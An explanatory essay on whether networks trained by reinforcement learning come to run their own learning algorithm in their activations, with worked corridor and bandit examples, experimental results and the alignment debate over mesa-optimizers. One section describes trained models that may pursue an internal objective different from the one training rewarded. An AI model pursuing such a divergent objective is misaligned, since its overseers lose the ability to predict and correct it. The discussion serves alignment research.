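# Would a Network Trained by Reinforcement Learning Rediscover Reinforcement Learning?

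## Reinforcement learning, optimal control and learning without weight changes

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving rewards, without being shown the correct action. The learner is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each unit influences the others. Some networks trained this way can still learn a new task after training has ended and their weights are fixed. They do badly at first, then improve as they receive rewards. The training procedure is no longer running, so it cannot be producing this improvement. One explanation is that the network has acquired its own RL algorithm, which runs in the changing activity of its units. Researchers disagree about what would count as evidence for this explanation and whether RL training tends to produce such an algorithm.

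### States, rewards and values

An agent is in a corridor of three cells, numbered 1, 2 and 3, with an exit at each end. It can step left or right. Leaving by the right-hand exit earns a reward of 1, every other step earns nothing, and either exit ends the run. Murphy (2024) works through the same example in *Reinforcement Learning*, but with a vertical corridor.

The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here is the agent's cell. The actions are stepping left and stepping right. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. A Markov decision process (MDP) specifies the whole problem. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the expected reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state and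 reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In the corridor, every transition probability is 0 or 1. On a slippery floor, a step to the right from cell 2 might reach cell 3 with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave the agent in cell 2.

The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over time, which can mean passing through many states that give no reward. Later rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward k steps from now is multiplied by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The value function V(s) is the expected sum of these discounted rewards from state s onwards, under a given policy. If γ is 0.9 and the agent always steps right, cell 3 has value 1, cell 2 has value 0.9 and cell 1 has value 0.81. The choice of γ affects whether an agent in cell 2 prefers to step right. With γ at 0, it has no preference, since neither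 step gives an immediate reward. With γ at 1, it is again indifferent, because it could step left, turn round and still collect the full reward. At 0.9, stepping right is worth 0.9 and stepping left is worth 0.729.

The values of neighbouring states constrain one another. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman wrote down the constraint that holds for the best possible policy, and the equation now carries his name:

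V(s) = maxₐ ( R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) )

The value of a state is the immediate reward for the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. In cell 2, stepping right gives 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and stepping left gives 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so the value is 0.9. The optimal values are the only ones that satisfy the equation at every state. An agent that has these values and knows where its actions lead can act optimally by choosing the action that attains the maximum.

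### When the dynamics are known, and when they are not

How an agent finds those values depends on what it knows at the start. The term "optimal control" came into use in the late 1950s, according to Sutton and Barto's (2018) standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. It described the problem of designing a controller that minimises or maximises some measure of a system's behaviour over time. Conventionally, the designer knows the system's dynamics and so can compute the best actions. Dynamic programming, Bellman's family of methods for this problem, solves his equation directly.

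One such method, value iteration, starts by setting the value of every cell in the corridor to 0. It then computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equation for each cell, replaces the old values with the results, and repeats. The first sweep gives cell 3 its value of 1 and leaves the others at 0. The second gives cell 2 its value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 its value of 0.81. Three sweeps therefore produce the exact values without the agent taking a step. The drawback is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe the state, which Bellman called the curse of dimensionality.

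Reinforcement learning, in the narrower sense, starts where that knowledge is missing. The agent does not know the transition probabilities or the rewards and has to find out by trying. The survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the line in the same place: dynamic programming needs complete knowledge of the MDP, while temporal-difference (TD) methods learn from sampled transitions without a transition model. The simplest TD method makes one small correction after each step:

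V(s) ← V(s) + α ( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) )

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state just reached, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the agent's current estimates are 0.2 for cell 2 and 0.6 for cell 3, α is 0.1, and the agent steps from cell 2 to cell 3 and receives no reward. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The TD error is the target minus the old estimate, or 0.34. The update adds a tenth of this error to the old estimate, giving 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.234.

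The estimate for cell 2 improved even though no reward arrived on that step, because the update used the estimate for cell 3 in place of the rewards still to come. Information about reward travels backwards in this way, one state at a time. If all estimates start at 0 and the agent keeps walking from cell 2 to the right-hand exit, the first trip raises only the estimate for cell 3, to 0.1. The second trip also raises the estimate for cell 2, to 0.009. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (Jensen, 2023) shows the same pattern in a larger grid, where the TD error moves back during learning from the rewarding state to the states that lead up to it. This backward-moving error is one thing researchers can look for inside a network.

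An agent that has learned only state values cannot tell which action is best unless it also knows where each action leads. Q-learning does not need this knowledge, because it keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and moves it towards r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′). Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters so that actions followed by high reward become more probable. Actor-critic methods combine such a policy with a learned value function, which provides the baseline for judging whether a reward was better or worse than expected.

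All of these can be model-free, meaning the agent chooses from stored values or habits with little computation at the moment of choice. A model-based agent learns a model of how the world responds to its actions and uses it to plan, simulating the consequences of different choices before it acts. According to Jensen, model-based methods usually need less experience, but they need more computation for each decision.

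The distinction between optimal control and learning is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Sutton and Barto count optimal control methods as reinforcement learning methods, though they admit that this "feels a little unnatural" because nearly all conventional optimal control methods require complete knowledge of the system. They point out that many dynamic programming algorithms approach the answer by successive approximation, much as learning methods do. A trained network can also blur the distinction, because long training may have left a good model of the dynamics in its weights. Given a new goal in a familiar kind of world, such a network might have little to learn and only need to compute, which would be closer to optimal control than to trial and error.

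### Two places to keep what has been learned

A neural network holds information in two forms. The weights are the connection strengths, and training changes them gradually over a great many examples. The activations are the values that the units take while the network processes a particular input. In an ordinary feedforward network the activations leave no trace once the output is out. In a recurrent network, some of the connections form loops, so that the activations at one step feed into the next:

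h(t) = f( h(t−1), x(t) ; w )

The hidden state h(t) is a function f of the previous hidden state and the new input x(t), and the weights w determine f. When the weights are frozen, f stays the same but h still changes with every input, much as a program's code stays the same while the values of its variables change. If the inputs include rewards, the hidden state can depend on past rewards, and so can the next action. In *RL^2*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) describe their system in similar terms, with the weights encoding a fast learning algorithm and the activations storing that algorithm's state on the current task.

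Suppose the rewarded exit in the corridor is the right-hand one in half of all episodes and the left-hand one in the other half. Within an episode, the agent makes ten runs from cell 2, and the rewarded exit stays the same. A network with frozen weights whose only input is the current cell must follow the same rule on every run, so it can expect five rewards in ten runs. A network with memory can try the right-hand exit first, then keep using it if it is rewarded and switch to the left-hand exit for the remaining runs if it is not. It can expect nine and a half rewards. Its weights can store this procedure, but they contain no information about which exit is rewarded in the current episode. Such information would not be useful in the weights, because each exit is rewarded equally often across episodes.

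Learning without weight changes may require very little memory. A two-armed bandit is a standard test problem that works like a slot machine with two levers, each of which pays out with its own fixed, unknown probability. If the two probabilities are unrelated, four counts, the wins and losses on each lever, contain everything past pulls can show about them. A hidden state of a few dozen units can easily hold these four numbers.

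Recurrence is one way to give a network access to the past. A transformer, the type of network behind large language models, can instead take the record of past observations, actions and rewards as its input and recompute whatever it needs at every step. In either case, the record that the network can use to choose its next action is called its context. In-context reinforcement learning is when a network with frozen weights improves at a new task by using the rewards in its context.

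### The standard experiment

The paper by Duan and colleagues and DeepMind's *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016), both from November 2016, set the pattern for most later work. In both, the experimenters train a recurrent network on a large family of related tasks, which is called meta-reinforcement learning. At the start of each episode they draw a new task at random and reset the hidden state, so the activations carry nothing over from the previous task. At every step the network receives its last action, the reward that followed and, where there is one, the current observation. Duan and colleagues also give it a flag that marks the end of a run. The network then outputs its next action. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward before the next task begins. To test the network, the experimenters freeze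 the weights and present newly drawn tasks.

The two groups use the word "episode" differently. Duan and colleagues call the whole encounter with one task a trial and keep "episode" for a single run within it. They also state explicitly that the quantity to maximise is the reward summed over the whole trial, which makes exploration worthwhile. In the variable corridor, a first run that ends at the wrong exit earns nothing but shows where to go on the remaining nine. Only an objective that spans all ten runs gives credit for that information.

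During training, the algorithm uses the reward to change the weights, and the network also receives the reward as an input. Once the weights are frozen, the reward is only an input. When Wang and colleagues removed it and left the other inputs unchanged, performance on their bandit tasks fell to chance. Their design adapts 2001 work by Sepp Hochreiter and colleagues, in which a recurrent network received the correct answer to the previous step as an extra input and kept improving at new tasks with its weights fixed. Learning from rewards instead of correct answers is harder because a reward shows how well an action turned out but not which action would have been better, so the network has to explore.

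The outer algorithm is the training procedure that changes the weights, and the inner algorithm is whatever procedure the trained network carries out in its activations while its weights stay fixed. The essay *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* uses the same terms for a program trained to play Pac-Man, where the inner algorithm turns pixels into moves and the outer algorithm edits the inner one so that it plays better. An inner algorithm need not learn anything. A Pac-Man player that reacts only to the current screen has an inner algorithm, but with frozen weights it will play no better in its thousandth game than in its first. Wang and colleagues stress that when the inner algorithm does learn, it can differ sharply from the outer one in its effective learning rate and in how it explores.

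### The question

Suppose an outer reinforcement learning algorithm has trained a network, the weights are now frozen, and the network is given a problem that was not in its training. Is the procedure that turns its context into its next action itself a reinforcement learning or optimal control algorithm? If it sometimes is, does training favour such an algorithm over other ways of getting the same reward?

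The first part is difficult because "reinforcement learning" refers primarily to a kind of problem rather than a method, as Botvinick, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications*. Sutton and Barto define a reinforcement learning method as any effective way of solving such problems. By that definition, every network that adapts to a new bandit with frozen weights already runs one, and the answer is trivially yes. A more informative answer has to describe the procedure the network uses. In the variable corridor, a network could earn its nine and a half rewards by updating value estimates from TD errors, by planning a route to the exit it currently infers to be correct, or by following a fixed rule of staying after a win and switching after a loss. All three produce identical behaviour there, so to tell them apart a researcher has to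 change the task until their predictions differ, or examine the network's internal activity.

The question reached AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, through the idea of a mesa-optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. This definition depends on internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in the bottle without searching for ways to do so. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that is itself an optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. In August 2020, Adam Scholl's post on the forum LessWrong, *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous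 emergence of learning*, relayed an interview in which Botvinick, DeepMind's director of neuroscience research, described a second learning algorithm emerging unplanned in networks like those of Wang and colleagues. Some readers took this as evidence that mesa-optimizers are likely and hard to avoid. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that it was "extremely basic RL theory", since an agent that cannot observe which task it faces must let its actions depend on its history.

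## What it could mean for a network to implement reinforcement learning

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, discussed the Botvinick interview in a 2020 post called *Mesa-Search vs Mesa-Control*. Like Botvinick and colleagues, he treated reinforcement learning as a task rather than an algorithm, which makes it odd to say that an agent has learned reinforcement learning inside itself. Sorting is also a task, so a program that puts names into alphabetical order sorts them, whatever its method. Saying that it runs quicksort is a further claim about its steps.

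Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, follow Sutton and Barto's broad usage and count any learning algorithm for sequential decisions as an RL algorithm, including imitation learning, which copies demonstrated behaviour. They add that a policy whose input is the agent's whole history effectively functions as an RL algorithm, since both turn a history into an action. Other researchers have a particular procedure in mind. The claim that a network implements reinforcement learning can mean at least five things:

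- Its behaviour improves because of the rewards it receives.
- It identifies which of its training tasks it is facing and applies what it already knows about that task.
- It approximates the Bayes-optimal policy, the best possible policy for an agent that knows how likely each task is but not which one it has.
- It runs a recognisable procedure, such as temporal-difference learning or planning.
- It is a general-purpose learner, which improves even at tasks far from those in its training.

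The list goes roughly from weak claims to strong ones, but a later claim can hold without an earlier one. For example, a network could run TD learning but work only in one narrow family of mazes, or it could learn well in almost any environment by a method that no textbook describes.

### Improvement that depends on reward

Rising rewards are not enough to support even the weakest claim. An agent may do better on later attempts because it has seen more of its surroundings, or because it can learn what an attempt should look like from any record of past attempts, good or bad. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) proposes a counterfactual test that pairs the same observation with different contexts. In the corridor, the experimenter could place an agent in cell 2 twice, once with a record in which the right-hand exit gave the reward and once with a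 record in which the left-hand exit did. The probabilities of the agent's actions should differ between the two cases. Even a large difference might be in the wrong direction, so the test also requires the change to raise the expected reward in the task that the context implies.

Two records of past attempts can differ in more than their rewards, so a stricter test changes only the rewards. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) showed language models their own earlier attempts at programming problems and at tasks in a text-based science environment, each with its score. The models did better than models without such a record, but they did almost as well when the researchers inverted, randomised or removed the scores. The recurrent networks of Wang and colleagues fell to chance on bandits without their reward input, so they depended on reward in a way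 that these language models mostly did not.

An agent can respond to reward while remembering almost nothing. Suppose arm B of a bandit gives a reward with probability 0.9 in half of all episodes and 0.1 in the other half, while arm A always gives one with probability 0.5. An agent that stays with B after a win and leaves it after a loss is responding to reward, but it abandons B after a single loss even if nine wins came first. An agent that tracks which kind of episode it is in would stay, because each win multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by nine and each loss divides them by nine, so after nine wins and a loss the odds are about 43 million to one. An agent that ignores an isolated loss in this way is accumulating evidence about its task, not just reacting to the latest reward.

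### Identifying a known task

Task identification means that an agent recognises which task it faces, out of those it has already mastered, rather than learning a new one. The weights hold a solution for each task, and the agent uses the context only to select one. Its behaviour can look exactly like learning, because it starts out uncertain and improves as it receives rewards.

The difference shows when the agent meets a payoff probability that never occurred in training. Suppose the experimenter trains an agent on the bandit above, where B pays with probability 0.9 or 0.1, then sets B to 0.6. After six wins and four losses, an agent that knows only the two original possibilities favors 0.9 over 0.1 by odds of 81 to 1, so it expects B to pay with probability 0.89. A second agent started by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Its estimate after w wins in n pulls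 is (w + 1)/(n + 2), which here is 7/12, or 0.58. If the experimenter now offers an alternative that pays with a known probability of 0.7, the first agent wrongly stays with B and the second switches.

The two agents differ only in their prior, which is the probability they assign to each possible task before seeing any evidence. Both update the prior on the evidence and average the predictions of the possible tasks, weighted by their updated probabilities. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes trained transformers with this pair of predictors. The "memorizing" predictor has a prior over the tasks seen in training, and the "generalizing" predictor has a prior over the whole distribution those tasks came from. Neither prior is better in every world. If 0.9 and 0.1 are the only payoffs that ever occur, the agent that estimates 0.58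 makes worse use of the evidence than the other agent.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) measured this distinction in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*. They generated many image-classification tasks from one set of handwritten digits by scrambling the pixels and reassigning the labels. They then gave a frozen transformer a sequence of labelled examples from one task and compared its accuracy at the start and end of the sequence. A network that has memorised its training tasks does well on them immediately and doesn't improve. A network that identifies tasks improves on those it has seen but not on new ones. A general-purpose learner improves on both, including tasks made from a different set of images.

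Moeini and colleagues suggest that the early meta-reinforcement learning agents may have done well only on tasks similar to their training tasks because they relied on task identification. A network that does this finds the training tasks that best match its history and acts as if it were in one of them. This fits the poor generalisation, but a network that has learned to estimate payoffs over a limited range could also fail outside that range.

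### The Bayes-optimal policy

Choosing well takes more than an accurate estimate of each arm, because a pull also brings information that can improve later choices. The Bayes-optimal policy weighs the two correctly. Given a known probability P(θ) for each task θ, it is the policy π with the highest expected total reward over the T steps of an episode:

π* = argmax_π Σ_θ P(θ) E[ r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T | θ, π ]

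*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same policy step by step. At each point, the policy takes the action with the highest expected sum of future rewards, given everything observed so far and assuming the best possible choices afterwards. It needs no separate bonus for exploration, because that sum already includes the later rewards that useful information makes possible. The policy is optimal relative to P(θ), so it is not guaranteed to do well on tasks to which P(θ) gives no weight.

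A two-armed bandit with two pulls can be solved by hand. Suppose arm A gives a reward of 1 with a known probability of 0.55, and arm B gives the same reward with an unknown probability that is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Pulling A twice gives an expected total reward of 1.10. The expected reward from pulling B first is only 0.5 on that pull, so an agent that considers only the next pull chooses A.

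But a pull of B also reveals something about B. After a win, the estimate for B rises to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2) = 2/3, which is better than A, so the agent should stay. After a loss it falls to 1/3, and the agent should move to A. A win and a loss are equally likely at the start, so the expected total is

0.5 + 0.5 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 0.55 = 1.108

This beats 1.10. The Bayes-optimal policy gives up 0.05 on the first pull and more than recovers it on the second.

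Thompson sampling, a well-known method for bandits, uses the same beliefs but picks each arm with the probability that it is the best one. At the start B is better than A with probability 0.45, so Thompson sampling pulls B first 45 per cent of the time. Over the two pulls it earns an expected 1.074, which is less than it would earn by never trying B. Sometimes it tries B only on the last pull, too late to use what it learns, and when it tries B first, it sometimes stays with B after a loss or leaves B after a win. Run and Ding give a formula for what they call a Bayes-adaptive rule, which averages the best policies for each possible task, weighted by the task's probability. In this bandit their formula gives Thompson sampling, not the Bayes-optimal policy.

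According to Ortega and colleagues, a network that learns to predict the actions of experts who already know the task approaches Thompson sampling, and a network has to train on the rewards themselves to approach the Bayes-optimal policy. Showing that a network is near Bayes-optimal therefore requires checking how it explores as well as how accurate its estimates are. The two-pull bandit is one way to check exploration, since an agent that pulls B first accepts a lower immediate reward to gain information.

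Such a policy needs to remember only a sufficient statistic, a summary of the past that contains everything relevant to future decisions. For a two-armed bandit, one such statistic is the set of four win and loss counts, two for each arm. After twenty pulls there are 4²⁰ possible histories, more than a trillion, but only 1,771 possible sets of counts. Ortega and colleagues describe an ideal agent's memory as a state machine, a set of states with a rule for moving between them. Each state stands for one value of the statistic, so in a coin-tossing task, heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads. Training does not force a network to find the smallest such machine, so two networks can make the same choices from differently organised memories.

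### One behaviour, several procedures

Two different programs could play the two-pull bandit. The first is a Bayesian planner. It stores a probability distribution over B's payoff, works out how a win or a loss would change it, computes the best second pull in each case, and compares the totals. The second is a lookup table with three entries: pull B first, stay with B after a win, and switch to A after a loss. The table contains no probabilities, and using it involves no planning. Both programs choose the same actions in every possible case, so a record of behaviour on this bandit can't show which program produced it.

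They differ when the problem changes. Let q be the probability that A pays. For q between 1/3 and 2/3, trying B first is worth 5/6 + q/2 and pulling A twice is worth 2q. The two are equal when q is 5/9, or about 0.556, so a small increase from 0.55 changes the best plan. Reducing q below 1/3 also changes it, because B is then the better choice even after a loss.

| Probability that A pays | Pulls | Bayes-optimal plan | Expected reward of that plan | Expected reward of the lookup table |
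|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 2 | B, then B after a win or A after a loss | 1.108 | 1.108 |
| 0.60 | 2 | A twice | 1.200 | 1.133 |
| 0.30 | 2 | B twice | 1.000 | 0.983 |
| 0.55 | 1 | A | 0.550 | 0.500 |

The table and the planner also choose differently in a longer episode. Suppose there are five pulls, A wins with probability 0.55, and B has won once and then lost once. Three pulls remain, and the estimate for B is 1/2. The table switches to A, for an expected total of 3 × 0.55 = 1.65. The planner pulls B again. If B wins, its estimate rises to 3/5 and the last two pulls are worth 1.22. If B loses, the planner uses A for both, which is worth 1.10. Its expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.22 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 1.66, slightly more than it would get by switching to A.

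This test works only if the network's input includes A's payoff and the number of pulls left. Suppose every training episode set A's payoff to 0.55 and allowed two pulls. A network could build both numbers into its weights and still plan with them. If the experimenter then changed A's payoff without showing the change in the input, the network would plan correctly for the old bandit and behave just like the lookup table. A failed test can therefore mean either that the network does no planning or that it plans with an outdated model.

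Passing the test doesn't prove that the network plans either, because a larger lookup table could list the right action for every payoff and horizon in training. The evidence for planning gets stronger as the experimenter adds problems that a table of plausible size could not cover.

Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared agents' internal states as well as their outputs. They say that agent M simulates agent N if every internal state of N can be matched with a state of M so that the two agents move through their matched states in step and give the same outputs. The recurrent networks they trained on small prediction and bandit tasks came close to matching the Bayes-optimal agent in this way.

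Simulation is a demanding criterion, but it cannot distinguish the planner from the lookup table. Before its second pull, each program needs only three states: nothing yet, a win on B, and a loss on B. The two programs match perfectly in their states and outputs. They differ in how they compute an action from a state, which the comparison of states leaves out. Ortega and colleagues call the Bayesian updates in a trained network "amortized", meaning that the network only applies the result of computation already done during training. A network could therefore match the Bayes-optimal agent in both its choices and its memory without planning.

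The same ambiguity affects update rules. With no next state to consider, the TD rule for an arm reduces to V ← V + α(r − V). If α and the starting estimate are both 0.5, a win followed by a loss takes the estimate to 0.75 and then 0.375, while a loss followed by a win takes it to 0.25 and then 0.625. The order matters because this rule gives more weight to recent rewards. An agent that counts wins and losses arrives at 1/2 either way. This experiment can therefore distinguish the two agents. If A's estimate is 0.55, then after a loss and then a win on B, the TD agent would choose B and the counting agent would choose A.

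But suppose the learning rate shrinks, so that α is 1/3 on the first pull of an arm, 1/4 on the second and 1/5 on the third. The TD estimate is then (w + 1)/(n + 2) after every pull. A win on the first pull gives 0.5 + (1/3)(1 − 0.5) = 2/3, as in the Bayesian calculation. An agent that corrects an estimate by its prediction error now produces the same estimates as an agent that stores counts and divides them, whatever the sequence of rewards. To tell which one a network contains, a researcher has to find the error signal or the counts among its activations, change them, and see whether the choices change as predicted. Work of this kind has found TD learning in the weights of a small transformer.

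An agent's improvement on new tasks does not by itself show which procedure its network runs. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that trained on one set of bandits and then improved on others in which the opposite arms were best. The paper infers that the only plausible explanation is some reinforcement learning process in the forward pass, the computation that turns the network's input into its output. The result does rule out that the weights simply store which arm is best. But a network could succeed on the reversed bandits by counting wins, running the TD rule or planning. The inference is sound if "reinforcement learning process" covers all three, but then it does not identify which one the network uses.

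### Learning far from the training tasks

A hand-written algorithm such as Q-learning applies to any problem with a manageable number of states and actions, not just to one family of mazes or bandits. A network that has learned a general-purpose algorithm should have some of this generality. Researchers can test for this by changing something that stayed the same throughout the network's training.

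Suppose a network trained only on arms with fixed payoffs has learned to keep perfect counts, and is then given a bandit in which arm A gives a reward on every odd pull and arm B on every even pull. An agent that noticed the pattern would win every time. The counting network cannot detect it, because counts don't record the order of events. Order did not matter in any training task, so the network, which is optimal for those tasks, discarded the information it now needs. Run and Ding raise a related problem for changing environments, where old rewards can become misleading and an agent has to judge which parts of its context still apply.

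No learner passes every test of this sort. Q-learning would also fail on the alternating bandit unless the designer included in the state whether the next pull is odd or even. Any learner is general only over some range of problems, so a claim of generality should state that range. The range was fairly wide in the experiments of Kirsch and colleagues. Networks trained on few tasks memorised them, and networks trained on more tasks learned to identify them. Networks trained on at least 8,192 scrambled versions of the digits improved on new scramblings, and also on pictures of clothing. All of these were classification tasks with correct labels in the context, so the networks did not have to explore or trace a reward back to an earlier action.

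### Search, control and rainy days

Demski's post makes two distinctions that apply across the five readings. The first is between search and control. A searching system scores several candidates against an objective and picks the best. A controller steers by feedback. A thermostat, for instance, compares the temperature with a set point and turns the heating on or off, without comparing possible futures. A commenter, Nevan Wichers, had argued that the experiments with recurrent networks gave no evidence of search, and Demski agreed that such networks might be closer to thermostats, moving towards a goal by simple heuristics.

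This matters because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by its internal search. The Bayesian planner in the two-pull bandit fits their definition because it compares plans by expected reward, but the lookup table does not. TD learning is harder to classify. Each update adjusts an estimate in response to an error, much as a thermostat responds to a temperature gap, and the agent may then only choose the larger of two stored values. A network could therefore run a textbook RL algorithm in its activations and barely count as a mesa-optimizer. Demski thought such a network would still be more worrying than a bag of heuristics, because an RL algorithm can adapt to new situations and find novel behaviour. One reader replied that most RL training algorithms look like a thermostat on top of a model, and that Demski was underestimating what such thermostats can do.

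Demski also distinguished a learning algorithm from a very good conditional model, one that encodes how the future depends on the past. He illustrated this with a series of imaginary climates, each less regular than the last, in which a system with frozen weights has to forecast tomorrow's weather.

In the simplest climate, rain always comes in pairs of days. A system that predicts a second rainy day after the first has learned a fact about the weather, but nobody would call the prediction itself learning. In the next climate, rainy spells vary in length, and a rainy day makes rain more likely tomorrow. After seeing one rainy day, the system forecasts better on the "rainy day task", an improvement Demski jokingly called one-shot learning. In the third climate, every further rainy day makes the next one more likely, so the system keeps improving as it receives more examples, as frozen networks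 reportedly do in the experiments.

Finally, the rules for the weather change over time. Sometimes rain and sun alternate, sometimes each day is independent of the last, sometimes a wet spell becomes more likely to end the longer it lasts, and sometimes a pattern such as rain, rain, sun repeats. To forecast well, the system has to work out from recent days which rule currently holds. Demski thought the system's model now starts to resemble a general-purpose learning algorithm, although no single step in the series added one. He suggested that at some level of complexity, a general way of adapting may be easier to acquire than a separate response to every pattern.

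The same predictions can be described as learning or as knowing a rule. Suppose that each season has its own fixed chance of rain, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. After n rainy days and no dry ones, the chance of rain tomorrow is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Now suppose that there is no hidden chance, and each day's weather is drawn from an urn that starts with one blue ball for rain and one yellow ball for sun. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. The chance of rain after n rainy days is again (n + 1)/(n + 2). In fact, the two climates give the same probability to every possible sequence of days, so a good forecaster will make identical predictions in both. Yet it is natural to say that the forecaster learns the season's chance of rain from examples in the first climate, and that it knows how tomorrow depends on the past in the second.

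Demski connected this to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, which could do some arithmetic after seeing a few worked examples in its prompt. The blogger nostalgebraist had argued that GPT-3 probably used the examples to recognise that the text contained arithmetic, then drew on an ability it already had, since it was unlikely to learn arithmetic from so few examples. This is task identification, which Demski called "task location". He admitted that the boundary is fuzzy. A model that writes a parody of Harry Potter after a minimal demonstration is doing something new, but it relies on a great deal of prior knowledge and could not relearn the same task in an alien language with its weights frozen. Even so, Demski leaned towards keeping the distinction and reserving "mesa-learner" for systems that have acquired a general-purpose learning algorithm.

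### A difference of degree or of kind

A reader of the post replied that these cases lie on a continuum. The reader granted that the distinction is meaningful, but saw it as a difference of degree, like that between warm and hot water. Human reasoning could also pass for a very good conditional model, and few people would deny that humans learn. On this view, whether a network "really" learns has no definite answer, and the useful questions are how wide a range of tasks it adapts to and how quickly.

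Experiments on transformers that predict sequences support this reply as far as behaviour goes. Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on three kinds of problem: guessing the contents of urns, fitting straight-line relationships and classifying items. They could describe a network's predictions throughout training as a weighted average of the memorizing predictor and the generalizing one, with weights that shifted with the length of training and the number of tasks. A network partway through such a shift is neither purely identifying a task nor purely learning a new one. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) similarly treats errors in selecting the right task and errors in generalizing to unseen tasks as two components of one network's performance.

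Smoothly changing behaviour can still come from distinct mechanisms if their relative influence shifts gradually. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports evidence of distinct mechanisms in transformers' attention heads, which carry information from one part of the input to another. Removing one group of heads destroyed the network's ability to recognise which labels the task used. Removing another group left recognition largely intact but made the network choose the wrong label more often.

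Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced the two abilities in a simpler setting. They trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed number of Markov chains, random processes in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. A network can predict the next symbol by working out which training chain produced the sequence and recalling that chain's probabilities, which takes only a short sequence but requires the weights to store every chain. It can also count how often each symbol has followed the current one so far, which needs a longer sequence but also works for chains it has never met.

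The researchers found a different circuit for each method. The circuit that identifies chains pools information from the whole sequence into a summary of the chain, which later layers use to retrieve the stored probabilities. The circuit that counts looks back for earlier appearances of the current symbol and reads what came next. Networks trained on few chains ended up identifying them, while those trained on many ended up counting. With an intermediate number of chains, a network first learned to count, then switched to identification with more training and lost its ability to handle new chains.

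Some of these changes were abrupt. During training, the networks suddenly began counting transitions between symbols, replacing a cruder method based only on how often each symbol occurred. Their ability to identify known chains improved gradually as they came to use transitions as well as frequencies. Gibson and colleagues showed with a simplified model that the circuit for identifying known chains can, under some designs, generalise optimally to new ones. A researcher who has traced a circuit correctly may therefore still be unable to tell whether a network is identifying a task or learning it, unless they also test the network on tasks that its weights could not have stored.

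## The argument that training favours an inner learner

Demski's post raised the question of why training would produce an inner RL algorithm at all. The outer algorithm already estimates the values of states and actions, passes those estimates back from later states to earlier ones, and uses them to improve the agent's choices. Repeating this process inside the network seems redundant when training could make the existing estimates more accurate.

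Demski suggested two reasons why training might favour an inner learner. The first is that if the outer reward is sparse, the outer algorithm learns slowly, and an inner algorithm with its own reward function could get faster feedback. In a long maze with a single reward at the exit, a network might treat each door it opens as a success. The second, which he thought more likely, is that the outer algorithm's learning rate is too low or adapts badly to the situation, and an inner algorithm does better by adjusting its own. In the comments, Evan Hubinger added that the outer algorithm learns only after the agent has acted, which may be too late.

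### Five premises and two conclusions

These answers can be combined with Shah's point that an agent which cannot observe its task must let its actions depend on its history. The resulting argument has five premises:

- Tasks vary, and the agent cannot observe which one it faces.
- The best action depends on what happened earlier in the episode.
- The outer algorithm changes the weights too late or too slowly to supply this dependence.
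- The network has memory, so past events can affect its actions.
- Training finds or stores an adaptive procedure more easily than a separate answer for every task.

If all five hold, we should expect the network to learn while it acts. The Botvinick interview drew attention for a bolder claim, that the network learns by reinforcement learning. This doesn't follow from the five premises, because training selects networks by the reward they collect, and a network that counts wins can collect as much as one that runs a TD rule. The bolder claim also requires that, among the procedures that adapt well enough, training tends to find one that is an RL algorithm in the narrower sense.

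### What the outer algorithm cannot supply

Hubinger argued in his comment that an RL algorithm updates the network only after the episode's actions are over, so any learning needed during the episode has to happen inside the network. Vlad Mikulik, one of his co-authors on the mesa-optimizer paper, replied that this isn't true of all RL algorithms, since a designer can update the weights after every observation (his replies are in *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*). He suspected that a recurrent network trained this way on many bandits would still learn to learn, in which case the delay cannot be the fundamental reason that networks learn to learn.

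Hubinger replied that even the fastest update comes after the action it is based on. He argued that if every efficient way of approximating the optimal policy has to carry out some operation f before choosing an action, then the network itself must carry out f, because gradient descent can respond to a situation only after the network has acted in it.

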